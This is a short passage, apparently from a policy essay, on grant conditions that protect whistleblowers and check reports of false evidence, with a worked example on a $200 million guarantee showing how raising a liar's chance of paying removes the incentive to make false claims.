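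The agency can use the conditions of the grant to fill these gaps. It should give all staff the same protection as the employees whom evaluators interview, and a confidential way to report false or missing evidence. A reward may tempt someone to make a false accusation, so the agency should respond to a report by checking records or repeating a test rather than cancelling the grant at once. In the example of the $200 million guarantee, suppose this protection doubled the chance that a liar would have to pay, from 20 to 40 per cent. A developer that was sure to pass the test would then lose $40 million on average by making a false claim, instead of gaining $80 million.
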